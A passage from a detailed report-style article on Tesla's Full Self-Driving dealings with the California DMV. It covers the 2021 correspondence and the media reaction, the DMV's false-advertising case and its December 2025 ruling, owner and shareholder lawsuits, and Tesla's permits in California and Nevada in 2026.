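Six weeks after the call, Acosta sent Williams a letter recording what the DMV had understood. According to the letter, Tesla was doubling the pilot and would share its video with the agency. "Notwithstanding other public messaging from Tesla" about full automation, the company had repeated that City Streets was currently Level 2. Tesla would seek permits before autonomous vehicles operated on public roads if it developed features at Level 3 or higher.

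Acosta then encouraged Tesla to tell customers, buyers and the general public clearly what the feature could do and why drivers had to monitor the car. He warned that the public's misunderstanding of the technology's limits, and misuse of it, "can have tragic consequences". The letter does not mention a fatal Tesla crash in Texas four days earlier, but the Los Angeles Times noted the timing. According to the first police account of that crash, nobody had been in the driver's seat.

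The letter was mild for a regulator that had just heard an engineer contradict the chief executive. Acosta set no deadline and did not ask Tesla to correct Musk's forecast. But he put on record, in a letter to Tesla's lawyer, that the company's public message differed from its message to the state. Williams replied the next evening with thanks and a promise to call with an update on "general progress (it's minor, nothing big)". Because Williams disputed nothing in the letter, it is better evidence than the memo of what Tesla had told the DMV about City Streets. It is not evidence for the memo's sentence about engineering reality, which Acosta left out.

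### The reaction

When PlainSite published the first set of records in March, much of the coverage accused Tesla of telling customers and investors one thing and the authorities another. Axios reported that the DMV had told Forbes it was still gathering information and would not comment on whether the name "Full Self-Driving" misled customers. By May 17, eleven days after the memo came out, the DMV had confirmed to the Associated Press that it was reviewing Tesla's advertising, in a story carried by Fortune (2021).

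The memo was easier to report than the letters because it showed one named engineer contradicting Musk. Some outlets reported it inaccurately. Input wrote of Tesla's "own engineers", though Acosta had named only one. NBC Bay Area softened the memo's wording to say that Musk's messaging did not "always" match reality. Claims Journal combined a quotation from the memo with the warning about tragic consequences, which comes from the April letter.

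Posky thought that singling out Tesla missed the larger problem. Nearly every carmaker had promised self-driving cars before 2020, he wrote, and the public had grown so used to missed deadlines that nobody got upset. He wanted all carmakers held to the same standard. Engadget observed that the claims on Tesla's website were more modest than those of its chief executive, and that the disclaimers meant little when Musk contradicted them.

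Electrek defended Tesla both times, with reservations. In March it found nothing in the letters that contradicted the company's stated plan. It saw "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated", which it considered business as usual. It conceded that Tesla had invited the confusion by choosing the name "Full Self-Driving". In May it called the issue "overblown". It argued that engineers would obviously be more careful with regulators than Musk was on Twitter, and that Musk probably believed his timelines even though Tesla kept missing them.

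The March defense is reasonable, because a Level 2 City Streets feature could coexist with a plan for something better. The May defense is weaker, because the DMV had asked about the same forecast that customers had heard and got a substantively different answer. Musk was certain of Level 5 that year, but the director of the software could not say. Someone deciding whether to pay $10,000 would have wanted to know that. Electrek's article also quoted Moore's answer without the sentence about engineering reality, so its verdict seems to omit the most damaging part. Its point about fraud is stronger, because the memo is evidence of what Moore told the DMV in March but does not show whether he had told Musk the same thing, or what Musk believed.

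Tesla no longer had a press office, and neither the company nor Moore gave reporters an immediate comment. Investors seemed untroubled, and the shares rose 1.3% the day after the release. Musk kept making optimistic predictions. According to Matsko's lawyers, he said on a call in July 2021 that he was confident the cars would soon drive themselves far more safely than the average person. Tesla had no Level 5 car by the end of that year, and in January 2022 Musk said he would be "shocked" if the company did not achieve self-driving safer than a human that year.

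## What regulators and courts did afterwards

The DMV accepted Tesla's Level 2 label for FSD Beta and did not require permits for customers' cars. It also spent more than four years pursuing Tesla for advertising the same software as if it could drive a car by itself. These positions are compatible because the advertising ban applied to cars that were not autonomous. But insisting that FSD was driver assistance strengthened the DMV's advertising case and would have made it harder to demand a permit.

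### The DMV's review of the Level 2 label

On December 7, 2021, Lena Gonzalez, chair of the California Senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, whether the beta endangered the public and what the DMV would do if it found the program unsafe. Gonzalez (2021), in *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*, wrote that she had seen videos in which the software seemed to make serious errors and only the driver's quick action prevented a collision. She did not know whether the videos were authentic or how the software performed overall. The DMV's answer depended on the system's automation level, which she had not asked about.

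Gordon sent her a five-page reply in January 2022. He wrote that FSD fell "outside the scope of DMV autonomous vehicle regulations" because it required a human operator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets*. The DMV had relied on Tesla's November 2020 demonstration, advice from experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and Tesla's own list of what the software could not do.

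These grounds were weak. The need for a human operator could not settle the question, because the DMV's definition of a test vehicle already included cars under continuous supervision. The demonstration and the list both came from Tesla, and they showed what the software could do in late 2020, not what Tesla intended it to become. Steven Shladover, a research engineer in the Berkeley group the DMV cited, told the Los Angeles Times that the group's work for the DMV had been purely technical. "We're not legal experts," he said. He also thought Tesla had made clear that its design intent for FSD was autonomous driving, which is the main premise of Widen and Koopman's argument.

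Gordon told Gonzalez that the DMV would revisit its position. The agency gave recent software changes as one reason, and InsideEVs' *DMV May Ask Tesla To Share Full Self-Driving Data After All* reported that "videos showing dangerous use" were another. In his letter of December 28, 2020, Williams had said that Tesla had nothing to report because it had tested no cars in autonomous mode, though InsideEVs and Electrek both described Tesla as having asked for an exemption from reporting. To get the reports, the DMV would have had to reject Williams's classification. Tesla would then have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

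In May 2022, the DMV told Gonzalez's office that it still had no timeline, and she was considering a hearing. Some time after July, Tesla demonstrated the beta to the agency again. InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV As Part Of Ongoing Probe* reported that Tesla tried to exclude outside consultants who had criticized the software, but the DMV refused.

The California DMV seems never to have announced the outcome of its review. The closest it came was in December 2025, in the advertising case, when it called the features driver assistance and stated that cars equipped with them still could not operate as autonomous vehicles. That judgment was about what the cars can do, and it did not answer the critics' question of whether a company needs a testing permit for an unfinished system that it intends to make autonomous.

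### The 2026 permit rules

California's 2026 rules for autonomous vehicles are clearer on that question. They cite the 2021 edition of J3016, which includes the sentence about test drivers that Smith could not find in the 2016 edition, and their definition of an autonomous vehicle takes the maker's goal into account.

The new rules strengthen the critics' legal argument but do not settle the dispute about Tesla's intentions. If Tesla began a customer beta under these rules with software that it meant to make driverless by the final release, it could not avoid the permit rules just by telling customers to supervise the car in the meantime. But if Tesla said, as Williams did in December 2020, that even the final release would need a supervising driver, the new wording would not make that answer false. The DMV would still have to decide whether it believed Tesla, and whether the feature under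 test was City Streets or the whole of FSD.

The DMV does not appear to have used the new definition against Tesla's supervised software. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported that days before the state issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. If a court struck down the whole package of rules, the new definition could be invalidated too.

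### The advertising accusations

The DMV began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021, the same month PlainSite published the memo of the March call. The publication may not have caused the investigation, since the DMV had written the memo itself and had held Tesla's letters for months.

In July 2022 the California DMV filed two accusations, which are formal charges against a license holder. One concerned Tesla's license to manufacture cars. The other, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc*, concerned its license to sell them. Both went to the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, where a judge hears evidence in a proceeding simpler than a court trial. The DMV amended the accusations in November 2023, and its later announcements give only that filing date.

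The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to two passages on Tesla's website. One described trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which Widen and Koopman had used as evidence of Tesla's design intent. In the other, Tesla told readers that they would only need to get in and tell the car where to go. While the case was pending, California passed a law against giving driver-assistance features names that would lead a reasonable person to think a car drives itself. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla’s Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* reported that legislators had drafted it partly because of Tesla's terms.

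The hearing took place on July 21–25, 2025. In its trial brief, the DMV argued that Tesla's advertising was misleading because it implied autonomy, while the systems were only Level 2, the classification Tesla had insisted on since 2020. Tesla would have had difficulty arguing that its cars were autonomous, because it would then have had to explain why it had no permits for them.

Tesla argued that it had always qualified the names with warnings that drivers must supervise the car. According to The Star's *Has Musk lied about self-driving Teslas?* (2025), a reprinted Los Angeles Times column, Tesla's brief said that the disputed sentences came from "an aspirational webpage designed to recruit engineers" and were not aimed at buyers. It added that the page no longer existed and that the DMV had no direct evidence of consumer confusion.

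The recruiting explanation is awkward for Tesla's position on permits, because if Tesla was hiring engineers to build a car that needed no action from the driver, it presumably intended to build one. Tesla could answer, as Williams had, that autonomy would come with later features.

### Tesla's claim of implicit approval

Tesla also argued that the DMV had waited too long. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) described a filing in which Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", because the agency had known about the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016 and had taken no action. Tesla further argued that the advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the First Amendment. Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, and WardsAuto reported that she thought the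 DMV deserved a chance to present its full evidence. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) noted that her ruling did not address the merits.

The published correspondence gives this defense some support. DMV officials had been writing to Tesla about its features since at least 2018, and in their late 2020 letters they asked what the software did without objecting to its name. Tesla could reasonably have concluded that the name was not a problem.

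Tesla also said that the DMV had never told it that its advertising "was or might be problematic". Acosta's letter of April 21, 2021 comes close to contradicting this, because it urged the company to explain the feature's limits to buyers. Tesla's statement may still be literally true, since he did not mention the brand names or call any advertisement unlawful. Tesla could not easily rely on any approval it had inferred after the investigation became public in May 2021, and the DMV's case concerned advertising from that month onward.

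It is unclear whether either side showed the judge the letters or the memo. Trellis mentioned neither in its account of the DMV's brief, which focused on website language from 2021 and 2022. The DMV planned to call two witnesses, an officer who had investigated the advertising and a legal expert on automation. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* stated that California's investigation had found Tesla telling the public one thing and the DMV another, but it did not list this finding among the judge's reasons. The DMV did not need the correspondence to prove that the cars required a driver, because Tesla agreed that they did.

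### The ruling and Tesla's lawsuit

The judge issued a proposed decision on November 20, 2025, and found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleading. According to Electrek, the judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. The judge found that "Autopilot" was not unambiguously false but could lead a reasonable person to conclude that the car did not need constant attention. The judge also rejected Tesla's claim that the "no action required" sentence described its future plans, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

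The judge proposed suspending both of Tesla's licenses for 30 days but did not propose restitution, because the case had not established a measurable financial loss. On December 16, the DMV adopted the findings and reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license, so the Fremont factory was not affected. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before a 30-day suspension of its dealer license would take effect. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would face no suspension.

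After more than four years, Tesla had changed two names and lost no days of sales. The finding that it had broken the law remained, and in February Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to overturn it. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* dates the complaint to February 13. Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that the company called the order "deeply flawed".

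Tesla repeated its free speech argument and added that it had not received a fair hearing, partly because the judge had shared the recommendations with the DMV but not with Tesla. It also criticized the DMV for relying on one expert who "was not a marketing expert or linguist", according to Gear Crushers' *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*. That criticism has some force, because the expert was evidently Smith, whose field is the law of automated driving, and the case depended on how ordinary buyers understood two product names. But the judge had also considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, according to Electrek. Tesla's complaint that the DMV had not proved the systems unsafe is weaker, since a name can mislead buyers about a safe product. The court had not set a trial date when Gear Crushers described the suit.

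### Lawsuits by owners and shareholders

Briggs Matsko's 2022 complaint became part of a consolidated case, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*. His lawyers had used the letters and the memo to argue that Tesla told the DMV about limits that it hid from customers.

To sue as a class, the owners later had to show that they had all seen the same misleading claim, which private letters to a regulator could not prove. They relied instead on the "hardware statement", Tesla's claim on its website that cars it had sold since October 2016 contained the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin certified classes of California buyers. A summary of her order, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), quotes her reasoning that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the packages would have read Tesla's description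 of them. She also thought that news stories and YouTube videos would have reinforced the message, even for people who missed the statement itself.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, disagreed on October 16, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the panel threw out the certification because there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. It did not decide whether Tesla's claims were false, and the case remains pending. The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such classes, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reported. If the ruling stands, thousands of California buyers will be unable to pursue their claims together, and few will hire a lawyer to sue individually over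 a $10,000 software package.

In June 2026 David Waller, a Kentucky owner who had paid $7,000 for Full Self-Driving Capability with a 2020 Model S, filed a related suit seeking a nationwide class. Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, includes evidence that was not available to Matsko in 2022. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers in the cars of customers who had bought the package. Hardware 3 is the generation before the one Tesla introduced in 2023. In April 2026 he said that it "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" and that the cameras would need replacing too. For owners suing over the hardware statement, Musk's remarks are probably better evidence than anything in the DMV file, because they come from the chief executive and directly concern the statement that the owners say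 misled them.

Shareholders who sued Tesla in 2023 had less success. Their suit challenged more than 20 statements about the technology's progress and safety, some from as early as 2019. Tesla called such statements "mere corporate puffery" and said that investors know how to discount executives' optimism. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding some statements to be puffery and others true or irrelevant. The Star reported that the investors had appealed. Moore's remark about "engineering reality" would probably not have helped them much, because it does not show what Musk himself believed.

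### FSD and Tesla's permits in late 2026

Tesla still sells the software in the United States as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it remains a Level 2 system. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading. The European name is close to how Williams described the product to the DMV in 2020.

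Tesla has again described its cars differently to the public and to regulators, this time for its California ride service. In December 2025, Electrek complained that Tesla was claiming to run robotaxis in the state when its cars were capable only of Level 2 driver assistance. In its 2026 filing with the utilities commission, which licenses paid passenger services, Tesla described the cars as having driver assistance. The discrepancy is easier to see than in 2020 because each car has a human driver.

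*特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026) reports that Tesla holds none of the commission's four kinds of autonomous vehicle permit. Tesla runs the service under a charter permit, the kind limousine companies use, and has carried passengers to and from San José's airport under it since October 2025. The article is AI-generated and should be treated with caution, but its account of the service fits Tesla's own filing. In December 2026 the commission made it easier for companies with autonomous permits to serve airports, but Tesla can't use the new procedure until it gets such a permit.

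Nevada has gone much further. On August 20, 2026, its transportation authority approved Tesla's application to carry paying passengers in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in the first year after it receives its permit, while Waymo and Aviari may each run up to 1,000, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

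The Nevada approval shows that Tesla was serious about driverless cars, as Widen and Koopman had argued. It also fits Williams's assurance to the DMV that autonomous features would come later, with any required permits. It does not show which feature Tesla was testing in 2020, because Tesla has had almost six years to change the software and its newer cars have different computers and cameras.

Musk's admission about Hardware 3 is more informative about the 2020 cars, which all had that hardware or something older. Tesla could not have made them drive unsupervised with software updates alone, whatever it intended at the time. This supports Williams's description of what the cars could do, but not necessarily his choice of level, which depended on Tesla's intentions. By 2026 Musk was also describing "unsupervised FSD" as an upgrade owed to buyers of the original package, which makes it harder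 to treat the supervised software and the promised driverless version as separate products.
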